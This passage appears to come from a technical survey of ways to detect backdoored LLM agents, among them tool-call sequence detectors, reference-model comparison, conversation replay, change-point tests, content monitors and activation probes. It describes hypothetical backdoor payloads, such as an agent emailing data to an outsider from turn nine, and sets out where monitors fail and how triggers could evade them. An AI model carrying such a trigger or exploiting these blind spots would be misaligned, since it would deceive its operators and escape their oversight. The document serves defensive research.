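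The rates below are per run or, for Advani, per plan. The false alarm rates for TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD are estimates from their reported precision and detection rates:

| Source | Input | Method | Source of anomalies | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang | Tool calls and arguments | Automaton with argument limits | Public attack suite | 1.5–12.6% of attacks succeeded | 2–12% |
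| *TraceAegis*, two best models | Tool calls, arguments and results | Order rules and LLM-written conditions | Malicious or altered tasks and tool results | 93–97% | 3–8% |
| Advani | Task and planned steps | Neural network that reconstructs plans | Steps that GPT-5 inserted | 86–93% | 4–10% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning, actions and results | Fine-tuned LLM | Mistakes planted in correct runs | 82% | About 17% |
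| Sequeira and colleagues | Tool order and origin of arguments | Learned patterns, then an LLM | Simulated prompt injections | 91% | 5% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the systems, because each was tested on different anomalies. Some of the anomalies may also have been easy to recognize for reasons that would not apply to a real attack.

*TraceAegis* used a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 300 anomalous traces for each. Half had calls in an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order but inconsistent content, such as back pain leading to a psychiatric referral. Harmless traces from the clinic agent averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for traces with an unfamiliar order and 6.6 for those with inconsistent content, so a detector may have been able to catch some anomalies from length alone.

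For the purchasing agent, the system caught all 150 traces with an unfamiliar order but at most 130 of the 150 with a familiar one. The false alarm rate depended heavily on the LLM that did the checking. For the clinic agent, it was about 36% with Gemma-3-27B and 3% with DeepSeek-V3. In a separate test at a technology company, the system found 132 of 140 disturbed sequences in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The researchers did not report a false alarm rate for that test.

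Advani created anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into a good plan, such as a check for scheduled tower maintenance in a task about a customer's phone services. The altered plans were therefore longer than the originals. Advani also tested the detector on 3,802 attacked runs from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval and 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. It flagged 86% of the attacked runs and 92% of the failure logs, but neither set included harmless runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The F-measure was 0.96 on plans with at most five steps but 0.87 on plans with 11 or more, which is a concern for triggers that appear late in a session.

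The anomalies in Liu and colleagues' data are mostly ordinary failures, such as choosing the wrong tool, repeating steps or continuing when the task is impossible, so the results provide little evidence about attacks. The ability to locate an error is still useful, because StepShield showed that an alarm can come before the misbehavior it supposedly detects. The fine-tuned model identified the right step and gave a sufficiently similar description of the error in 54% of cases, up from 6% before fine-tuning.

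The table's figures for Agent-Sentry come from a test on the same runs it had learned from. It allowed 94.6% of the harmless runs and 9.5% of the attacks. When it learned from only half of the runs and was tested on all of them, it allowed 79.6% of the harmless ones. If it allowed about 95% of the harmless runs it had learned from, it allowed only about 65% of the others. Ordinary use would probably be easier, because Sequeira and colleagues had removed duplicate runs and real users often repeat the same tasks. Agent-Sentry did better on AgentDojo, the public benchmark from which they had derived many of these runs. With Agent-Sentry, 3.7% of attacks succeeded there and the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks, compared with 47.7% and 77.3% without protection.

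The learned patterns seem to help the LLM check stop more attacks. The LLM check alone let 19.0% of attacks through, about twice as many as the complete system. But even when Agent-Sentry had learned from every run, the patterns left 23% of the workspace agent's runs and 70% of the Slack agent's undecided.

### How much does content add to order?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, by Sultan Zavrak, tested this by training the same kind of detector with and without the text of tool calls. The main dataset was RAS-Eval, with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Unlike stide or Praetor, the detector learned from labeled examples of both kinds of session.

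The study evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A neural network that received the tool names, their order, the length of each result and a coarse numerical code for the arguments scored 0.64. It scored 0.92 when Zavrak gave it embeddings of the arguments and results instead. A simpler method, which summarized the embeddings of all calls in a session and discarded their order, scored 0.975. It detected 93% of attacked sessions and falsely flagged 7% of harmless ones.

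The order of tool calls contributed so little partly because most of the attacks changed the arguments, the results or both, but not which tools the agent chose. An attack that skipped the support agent's summary would leave more evidence in the order.

The content score may also be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector could partly rely on differences in writing style. Zavrak found that tool names, lengths and argument codes did not reveal which model had produced a session, but did not check the text itself.

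Content was much less useful when an attack changed only the arguments. In one test split, the neural network detected 21 of 57 such sessions (37%), compared with 87% when the attack changed both arguments and results. The support agent's altered recipient is an argument-only change. A different address may change the embedding only slightly, even though the consequences are serious.

How the data was split affected the score almost as much as whether the detector used content. With a random split, the detector without content scored 0.90 instead of 0.64. The dataset contains only 80 distinct tasks, so a random split puts the same tasks in both the training and test data, and the detector can learn which tools belong to which task instead of how attacks differ from normal use. The detector with content gained less from a random split, rising from 0.89 to 0.99 with the network type used for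 this comparison.

### A telltale order that harmless sessions share

Some attacks do require a particular order of calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied an attack in which an agent saves a malicious instruction from a document to its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and emails information to the attacker.

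If the attacker's address is available only in memory, the agent has to retrieve it before it can send the email. In all 289 successful attacks of this kind, a retrieval came before the email or other act of sharing. However, the attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and none of the eight experiments was large enough on its own to rule out exceptions in 10% of cases.

The order is still a poor sign of an attack, because agents also consult their memory before sending legitimate emails. In tests of 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the same order. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct. An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended using this order as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that recommendation.

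Leong's classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but its data contained no harmless sessions. The 2,520 sessions produced only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table matched the classifier's performance. On combinations missing from the training data, the classifier did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

In one test, checking whether the recipient was outside the company flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails, and combining this check with the order of calls still flagged 45% of them. For the support agent, checking whether the recipient is the customer named on the ticket, as suggested earlier, would be more precise.

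The sequence that reveals an attack can also be missing from the record. In some agents, the surrounding software searches the memory and inserts the result into the prompt without a tool call. Leong tested one such design, and the retrieval did not appear in the record of any of the 57 successful attacks. Leong points out that Praetor and TraceAegis would also miss the retrieval, although they might still flag the email itself. A company can fix this by logging what the software retrieves as well as the agent's own calls.

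### Tests on models with a trigger in their weights

The five detectors in the comparison were tested on anomalies that came from outside attackers, altered tasks and tool results, or mistakes that an LLM added to correct runs. None was tested on a model with a trigger in its weights.

The sets of harmless runs, 100 in Dang and 1,000 in Advani, were also too small to show that false alarm rates were low enough for detecting rare misbehavior. Even if Advani's detector had raised no false alarms, its true false alarm rate could have been as high as about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

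The SilentCall monitor is an exception, although it was tested on only one payload and did not compare the order of commands with a profile. Pallakonda and colleagues tested it on 10,007 commands from the conversations they had used to train backdoored models. A small classifier, given each command without its context, flagged every malicious upload but also 16.35% of legitimate commands. A larger model then used the surrounding conversation to check whether the user's request justified the most suspicious commands. This reduced the false alarm rate to 1.73% without missing any malicious uploads.

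*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes another agent with a trigger in its weights. When triggered, the agent reads the session's memory and then sends an outbound request that resembles an ordinary search. Leong found a similar order of actions in many harmless sessions, so a detector that relied on that order would probably raise many false alarms.

A sequence detector might do better against SilentCall, because the upload is an extra command that normal sessions lack. It would have a better chance if the trace distinguished uploads from other commands. If the trace recorded only the tool's name, the upload would look like one more use of the shell, and coding agents use the shell many times in a row.

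## Would a sequence detector notice a trigger that depends on the conversation?

A trace of tool calls doesn't record the turn number or a name in a user's message, so a sequence detector can pick up such a trigger only through the payload. The trigger still determines how often the payload occurs and whether the payload appeared in the sessions the defender used to build the profile.

The table below assumes a window long enough to cover a new order of calls:

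| Trigger | New order of tools | Familiar order, harmful argument | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn nine or later | Alarm on turn nine, unless the profile includes the model's own long sessions | No alarm from tool names; argument checks may raise one, unless the profile includes the model's own long sessions | No alarm |
| Parts spread over turns | Alarm after the last part arrives, if users rarely typed all the parts during training | Argument checks may raise an alarm, under the same condition | No alarm, unless a refusal replaces the agent's usual calls |
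| Rare conjunction | Alarm the first time it happens; the profile is probably clean | Argument checks may raise an alarm; the profile is probably clean | No alarm |
| Basis | Tests on other attacks for the alarm; reasoning for the effect of the trigger | Tests on other attacks for the alarm; reasoning for the effect of the trigger | Reasoning from what a trace records |

Every cell in the table is based at least partly on reasoning. Dang's results support the prediction that a detector would raise an alarm when tools are called in a new order, and Zavrak's detector caught fewer than half of the attacks that changed only the arguments, but neither study tested these triggers. Lu et al. and Tong et al. built models with text-only payloads for all three kinds of trigger but did not run a trace monitor on them.

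*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar gap between detecting bad actions and detecting bad statements, for a monitor whose input also includes the text and timing of each step. On a public benchmark of unsafe agent runs, the monitor caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

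Most testing misses a rare trigger, but the rarity also usually keeps the payload out of the detector's profile of normal behavior. If a trigger arises in 1 of 50,000 sessions and the defender trains on 10,000 sessions, the chance that none of them contains the payload is 82%. If the trigger is reaching turn nine, almost every long session contains the payload.

### A profile built from the suspect's own sessions

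Suppose the company records 1,000 sessions of the support agent before it starts monitoring. In 800, the conversation lasts five turns, and in 200 it lasts twelve. If the backdoor works 98% of the time, as Lu and colleagues' did on average, 196 of the long sessions contain a `send_email` directly after `read_ticket`. Both stide and t-stide would accept the email as normal, because each six-call window that spans the skipped summary makes up over 1% of the training data, about a thousand times t-stide's cutoff for rare sequences.

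The company could instead train only on the 800 short sessions, which contain no forbidden email. The result then depends on whether the profile records the turn number.

If the detector's profile of normal behavior includes no session longer than eight turns, every longer session raises an alarm. This would happen with a clean model as well as a backdoored one, so the alarms are not evidence of a backdoor. A company that estimated the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 should keep that estimate after 200 such alarms.

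If the profile omits the turn number, a harmless ninth turn looks like an earlier one and the forbidden email stands out. Omitting it is the better choice, but this assumes that a clean agent does the same things late in a conversation as early on.

Models can behave very differently late in a long conversation than they do at the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three ordinary models on keeping track of budgets, inventories and similar records over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and it also collapsed in conversations whose questions never became harder. When the models received a correct summary of the records instead of the full conversation, they answered 65% to 71% of the questions correctly after turn 20. Şenol measured answers rather than tool calls, so it is unclear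 how much the order of calls changes as a conversation gets longer. But a model that has lost track of its task may well look things up again or repeat steps, and a detector that relies on a profile of short sessions would flag those calls.

### Separate profiles for separate states

A defender can make the profile depend on the dialogue state $s$, so that it estimates

$$P(e_t \mid e_{t-3}, e_{t-2}, e_{t-1}, s)$$

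instead of leaving $s$ out. An email that is normal in a conversation about a refund could then raise an alarm in a conversation about a password.

Tracking the state of the conversation requires more data because it multiplies the number of possible sequences. Dang's customer-service agent had 15 tools, so a window of four calls has $15^4 = 50{,}625$ possible sequences. Distinguishing 15 turn numbers raises this to 759,375, and also distinguishing five kinds of request raises it to about 3.8 million.

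Most of these sequences never occur, so the company only has to record sessions until it has seen the harmless ones in every state. If a harmless sequence occurs on 1 turn in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 turns in a given state for a 95% chance of seeing it there at least once. If only 5% of sessions reach turn 12, recording 3,000 examples of that turn takes about 60,000 sessions. Widening Praetor's context split its training data in a similar way. The company would need less data if it grouped the turns into a few bands, such as 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9 or later, but it has to choose the bands without knowing which turns trigger the misbehavior.

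A state-conditioned profile also makes the effect of contamination worse. In the 1,000 sessions above, the forbidden email follows `read_ticket` on 196 of 6,400 turns, or 3%. On turn nine it does so in 196 of 200 cases, or 98%. A detector that flags actions with a probability below 5% would catch the email with the ordinary profile, but with a separate profile for turn nine it would treat the email as the expected next step.

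So conditioning on state helps only if the examples of normal behavior come from somewhere other than the suspect's triggered sessions.

### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

A reference model is one such source. Let $h_i$ be everything the agent has received before its action $a_i$. The defender feeds the same history to both models and adds up

$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

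The running log-likelihood ratio takes the dialogue state into account without a separate profile for each state, because the reference model reads the whole conversation.

A term is zero when both models give the same probability. If the suspect gives the forbidden email a probability of 98% on turn nine and the reference gives it 0.1%, the email adds $\ln 980 \approx 6.9$. The sum can also catch a payload that is only mildly suspicious each time. If the suspect has a 98% chance of ending its reply after one sentence and the reference has a 10% chance, each short reply adds about 2.3, and the sum passes 4.6 on the third one.

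If the reference model had produced the session, the sum would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a threshold of 4.6 ($\ln 100$), however long the session lasted. Schirmer and colleagues describe a monitor called E-valuator that uses the same mathematical result to compare successful with unsuccessful runs. E-valuator has to estimate its ratio from examples, which weakens the guarantee, but a defender who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the ratio directly.

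The guarantee holds only if a harmless suspect behaves exactly like the reference. A suspect fine-tuned for customer support will differ from it in harmless ways. If these differences add 0.05 per call on average, the sum reaches 4.6 after about 92 calls. The defender can subtract an allowance at each call, but then has to measure the false alarm rate on harmless sessions.

The closest experiments compare tokens instead of actions. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability that the suspect model gives each token by the probability that a reference model gives it. When the ratio reaches 20, the method replaces the token with one from the reference model. In tests on five backdoors, this reduced the attacks' success rate from between 20% and 77% of prompts to at most 3%. For the one backdoor in a multi-turn chat model, the rate fell from 65% to 2%. Even when the reference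 model contained a different attacker's backdoor, the attacks succeeded on at most 5% of prompts.

CleanGen repairs replies, but it would work poorly as a detector. It replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in harmless replies, which barely affected their quality. But if it flagged 2% of tokens independently, 87% of harmless 100-token replies would contain at least one flagged token. Counting the flagged tokens doesn't solve this, because for a backdoor that inserted one short line into computer code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in the triggered replies than in the harmless ones.

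The method also works only if the reference gives the payload a low probability. The suspect's probability can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. This may explain the results in *Merge Hijacking* (2025), where CleanGen completely removed a fixed sentence unrelated to the task but left about 70% of the attacks that made the model choose a wrong label. *CROW* (2024) reports that up to 67% of attacks still succeeded when the payload was a refusal. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), by contrast, CleanGen used a clean reference trained for the same task and reduced the success rates of three attacks from 90% or more to zero.

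For the support agent, the comparison could cover the cells of the table that a profile of tool names leaves empty. A reference model that gives high probability to emailing the ticket's customer should give very low probability to an outsider's address. It should also give low probability to the extra zero when the agent records a \$50 refund as \$500. These studies did not test such payloads, but the reasoning is fairly strong if the reference model does the job well.

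### Finding a reference

Defenders who lack a clean version of a suspect model can try to make one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, started from a public model they assumed to be clean and trained it to match the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. They then looked for other prompts on which the two models' activity differed.

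One suspect model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above harmless prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. High scores for near misses can lead an auditor toward an unknown trigger, but they don't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts.

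Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the method fails if the hidden behavior occurs on the harmless training prompts, because the reference then learns it too. This is the same problem as a contaminated profile. Short sessions are also a problem if the trigger fires on turn nine. If the matching prompts are all short, the two models may differ on a ninth turn for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

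Tong and colleagues avoided needing a second model by comparing the suspect model's final output probabilities with those from one of its intermediate layers. With both parts of the trigger present, their models refused in 63% to 99.7% of conversations. Favoring tokens that gained probability between the intermediate and final layers reduced the refusal rate to between 0.4% and 32%. The method depends on a conjecture that the intermediate layer counteracts the backdoor. They also had to weaken the correction over the course of each reply to protect the quality of harmless answers.

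A defender who can't read a model's probabilities can still compare outputs. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to an original model and an altered one and scored each answer for toxicity. Their test works like an imaginary gambler who starts with \$1 and bets repeatedly on how the two models' scores will differ. If the models behave alike, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20, so the test raises an alarm at that point.

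Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Those models had changed on many prompts, but a payload that appears on 1 prompt in 50,000 would hardly affect the scores. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes that no method that compares outputs can find a difference that never appears in them. The test would be much more powerful if the company gave both models conversations that had already reached a ninth turn.

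### Replaying one request at different depths

The company can also compare the suspect model with itself by placing one request, such as "Please check my latest ticket", after zero, four, seven, eight and twelve turns of harmless conversation. It simulates the tools so that no real email is sent. A backdoor that activates from turn nine onward should produce the payload in nearly every replay with eight or more earlier turns and in almost none of the others.

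Repeating a request without its history can't reveal a trigger that depends on the conversation, because every repetition is a first turn, no matter how many are sent. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses this kind of repetition as a baseline and proposes feeding each output back as the next input, so that a conversation builds up.

Replay assumes that a clean model would behave similarly at each depth, which is often false. *RealityTest* (2026) asked models whether they were AI after 0, 5, 10 and 20 turns of conversation. By turn 20, the same model could become much more likely to admit it in one scenario and much less likely in another. History also affected accuracy when Şenol gave models 48 math problems piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when it received only the user's messages, but 69% when it also received its own earlier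 replies. For Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 35% to 6%.

A difference in behavior between conversation depths is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. A sudden change at the same turn for many unrelated requests would be much stronger evidence, because the ordinary effects in *RealityTest* depended on the subject of the conversation. If 20 different requests produced none on turn eight and 19 forbidden emails on turn nine, a harmless explanation would be hard to find.

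The replay must also preserve whatever the trigger depends on. Lu and colleagues' backdoors mostly stopped working when the messages were in an unfamiliar format, so pasting the old conversation into a single message could hide them. Zhang and colleagues placed their trigger word in the model's own earlier answer, and note that existing defenses mostly look for triggers in the user's input. A replay that keeps the user's messages but generates new answers would often lose that word, so the company has to replay the recorded answers exactly.

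Replay is also useful after an alarm. Suppose an agent misbehaves on turn nine and the company suspects a trigger whose parts lie in different turns. It can run the session eight more times, each time replacing one earlier turn with a neutral one. (Deleting a turn would also change the number of every later turn.) If the misbehavior disappears only when the company replaces turn two or turn six, those turns probably contain the parts. This works only for a trigger that has already fired, because replaying ordinary conversations won't find a combination that none of them contains.

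### Testing for a change within a session

Change-point tests look for the moment when a stream of observations starts to follow a different pattern. A standard one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If $z_t$ measures how unusual observation $t$ is in standard deviations, CUSUM computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance $\kappa$ stops small random deviations from adding up.

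Suppose the support agent's replies from turn nine onward are two standard deviations shorter than its first eight. With $\kappa = 0.5$, each short reply adds 1.5 to the running total, which crosses the alarm threshold of 5 on turn twelve. This would detect a text-only payload without a reference model or a profile of other sessions. It assumes that the session starts out clean, that harmless sessions stay stable and that the payload continues long enough to be measured.

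A single email doesn't last long enough. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that there are lower limits on the delay of any change-point test, and that CUSUM comes close to them when false alarms are rare. The standard approximation for the delay is

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of harmless events between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence per event after the change, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. With one false alarm per 10,000 events and $D = 0.5$, the delay is about 18 events. To raise an alarm at the email itself, the evidence from that one event would have to be about 9.2, which means an action 10,000 times as likely after the change as before it.

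Dubey's experiments on agents show the same dependence on time. His monitor learns from healthy runs, predicts each step and applies CUSUM to the prediction errors. On a collection of failed runs from another project, it caught 51% of the failures in which the run continued for at least nine steps after the problem began, and none in which it continued for three or fewer. Because 61% of the failures ended within three steps, it caught 5% overall. Most of Dubey's own test cases were failures he introduced deliberately, such as loops and corrupted tool results, and none came from a backdoor.

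The monitor also needed separate calibration for each model. After calibration on one model, it raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Recalibrating on the second model restored its performance, but a defender who recalibrates on a backdoored model risks including the payload in the monitor's baseline of normal behavior.

Şenol tested change-point detectors inside 100-turn conversations. The models' accuracy began to fall on the first turn, so even the conversations meant to represent normal behavior contained a large change. When the detectors tracked accuracy, most settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. When they tracked other measures, they detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. Some of these measures are also poor signs of harm. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61%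 to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike.

Şenol's main monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, because it first had to collect a baseline. If the trigger fired at turn 9, most of that baseline would consist of misbehavior.

Pooling sessions makes the test more sensitive. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for a test on one conversation to detect the change 80% of the time. Combining six conversations turn by turn lowered the required drop to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. Pooling suits a turn-number trigger, which changes behavior at the same point in every session. If the trigger's parts arrive at different times across sessions, or if it fires in only one of the pooled sessions, averaging hides the change.

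An attacker can also avoid causing a lasting change in behavior. Lu and colleagues tested triggers that fire every second, third or fourth turn, so the behavior alternates between normal and harmful. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring the distribution of each output given everything before it. This is better suited to detecting such triggers, but it again requires a model of normal behavior in each state.

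### How many conversations would reveal the trigger?

Replay and change-point tests need a conversation in which the trigger occurs. If it arises in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a trigger arises in 1 of 50,000 conversations, a tester would need to run about 150,000 to have a good chance of encountering it. A tester who runs 2,000 has only a 4% chance. A state-conditioned profile would also need about 150,000 sessions to have a good chance of containing one normal example from a state that rare.

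A turn-number trigger is far easier to reach than a rare conjunction. If a backdoor works 98% of the time, two nine-turn conversations have a 99.96% chance of exposing it, provided that the tester recognizes the payload. An attacker could move the trigger to turn 100, but the tester would then need only a few 100-turn conversations. The number of turns the tester must run grows in proportion to the trigger's turn number, whereas for a rare conjunction it grows in proportion to how rare the conjunction is.

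*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a known failure still occurs after training meant to make it less common. The method measures how the training changed each token's log-probability, reverses and exaggerates that change until the failure becomes frequent, and calculates back to the real rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labeled runs, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands.

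These failures were rare because the model seldom produced them when sampled on a given prompt, not because the prompt itself was rare. The method also requires a test that recognizes the failure. A defender might adapt the method by exaggerating the difference between a suspect model and its reference model. Lu and colleagues' models produced the payload on about 0.04% of untriggered turns, and exaggerating the difference might make such leaks common enough to notice. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this adaptation, which would fail if the model had almost no chance of producing the payload without the trigger.

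The company can observe many more conversations by monitoring the agent in use than by testing it. With 10,000 sessions a day, a trigger that occurs in 1 of every 50,000 sessions would appear about once every five days. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per session would raise about 50 false alarms in those five days.

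## Do content, model internals or written rules add what sequences lack?

A record of tool names looks the same whether the support agent emails a customer or an outsider, and it leaves out everything the agent writes. The missing evidence may be in the text of the conversation, in the model's internal activity or in a written rule about what the agent may do. The table compares these for three payloads that leave the order of tools unchanged:

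| Payload | Order of tools | LLM that reads the content | Model internals | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summary, then an email to an outsider | No alarm | Alarm, if the monitor sees the ticket | Possible alarm | Alarm, if the rule covers recipients |
| A \$50 refund recorded as \$500 | No alarm | Alarm, if the monitor sees the promised amount | Possible alarm | Alarm, if the rule compares the two amounts |
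| One-sentence answers from turn nine | No alarm | Hard to distinguish from an ordinary poor answer | Possible alarm | No alarm, unless the rule sets a minimum standard |

These predictions are based on what each kind of evidence contains. A trigger has to change the model's internal activity before it can change the output, so internals could in principle reveal any payload, provided the detector recognizes the change.

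### Monitors that read the conversation

An LLM monitor reads the messages, the agent's written reasoning and the arguments of its tool calls, then judges whether an action is acceptable. It could compare the recipient of the forbidden email with the customer named on the ticket. It also needs no profile, so contaminated training sessions can't make it treat the email as normal. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), such monitors recognize a broader range of suspicious behavior than fixed checks of a trace, but they add cost, delay and a risk of false alarms. StepShield's LLM judge had a detection rate of 95% on one set of traces and 62% on another.

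In a long conversation, the monitor also has to react at the right turn. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate for users who spread a dangerous request over many innocent-looking questions. Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to turn $t$, including the reply the model is about to give, and let $g$ be the user's harmful goal. TurnGate should block the reply at turn

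$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if the conversation contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the goal. Two users who ask identical questions can reach this point at different turns, because it also depends on how much the model reveals.

To get training data, the researchers had an automated attacker question commercial models about chemistry and cybersecurity until it had enough information. This produced 8,000 harmful conversations, each with a known $t^*$. Another 8,000 conversations used similar technical terms for harmless purposes. TurnGate is a 4-billion-parameter model that learned from these labels and then from rewards for blocking at the right turn. The rates below are per conversation, for goals that did not appear in training:

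| Monitor | Missed | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked too early | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 16.6% |
| Same base model, trained with one label per conversation | 8.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation and planned reply | 78.7% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
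| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

TurnGate missed far fewer harmful conversations than the GPT-5.2 monitor at a similar false alarm rate. Part of this advantage probably came from learning patterns in one automated attacker's behavior. TurnGate missed 50% of harmful conversations when Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, and 41% when they did the reverse.

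The false alarm rate is also far too high for rare misbehavior. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be correct. The researchers deliberately chose harmless conversations that resembled the attacks, so ordinary conversations would probably raise fewer false alarms.

TurnGate addresses harmful users, so its results are weak evidence about triggered models. A user's dangerous goal leaves evidence in the questions that lead up to $t^*$. The support agent's first eight turns contain no such evidence, so a content monitor has to recognize the forbidden email from the email alone. The SilentCall monitor is still the closest test, and it caught every upload but was tested on only one payload.

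Companies already use content monitors on their own agents. Brömme cites a March 2026 disclosure in which OpenAI described low-latency monitoring of its internal coding agents for behavior that is suspicious or inconsistent with its policies. A company can check alarms from live use to learn how often they are correct, but it can't learn the monitor's detection rate this way because it doesn't know how much misbehavior the monitor missed. To measure the detection rate, it has to plant known misbehavior in realistic sessions.

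A content monitor can also lack the facts it needs. If a supervisor promised the \$50 refund by phone, a monitor that reads only the chat has no evidence that \$500 is wrong. To identify the short answers as a backdoor, the monitor might need to compare many sessions and detect that the short answers begin at turn nine.

### Linear probes

As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the list that layer $\ell$ produces at the last token of input $x$, and $u_\ell$ is a list of weights of the same length, the probe's score is

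$$\langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell \rangle$$

and the detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One way to choose the weights is to take examples of two opposite situations and subtract the average activations in one from those in the other. A high score then means that the new activations resemble the first situation more than the second.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They chose the weights using generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behavior. The resulting probes had an AUROC above 99% at distinguishing prompts that would set off the hidden behavior from those that wouldn't. They also worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two kinds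 of payload, insecure code and insults.

The probe reads the prompt before the model writes its reply, so it could raise an alarm after the trigger arrives but before the agent sends an email. A monitor of actions can't do this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that detecting when a model is about to misbehave is a different problem from finding the trigger.

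Even an AUROC of 99% may not be enough for rare triggers. If the scores of triggered and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC would detect only about a third of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were triggered, about a quarter of the probe's alarms would be correct. That would still be much better than most of the detectors discussed so far, but the estimate depends on the tails of the curves, where test sets have few examples.

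### Do probes work on other backdoors?

The sleeper models may have been unusually easy to probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was very prominent in the activations, but left open whether it would be as prominent in models that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

Researchers have used probes to detect strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) questions an assumption behind much of the work on such probes, that a deceptive model represents a conflict between its real aims and its claims. A model that represents its harmful behavior as justified might have no such conflict for a probe to detect. The support agent could be similar if training taught it that emailing the outsider is part of the job from the ninth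 turn onward.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such internal signs carry over to backdoors with different triggers and payloads. The payloads included compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, wrong sentiment labels and dangerous medical advice for users in one country.

In one test, researchers pushed the model's activations along the direction of a probe that separates good from bad behavior in general. Pushing toward bad behavior produced the payload on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Pushing toward good behavior on triggered prompts cut the attacks' success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. The direction therefore seems related to misbehavior in general, but most of these backdoors could work without it.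 The test examined what causes the payload, so it is only indirect evidence about detection.

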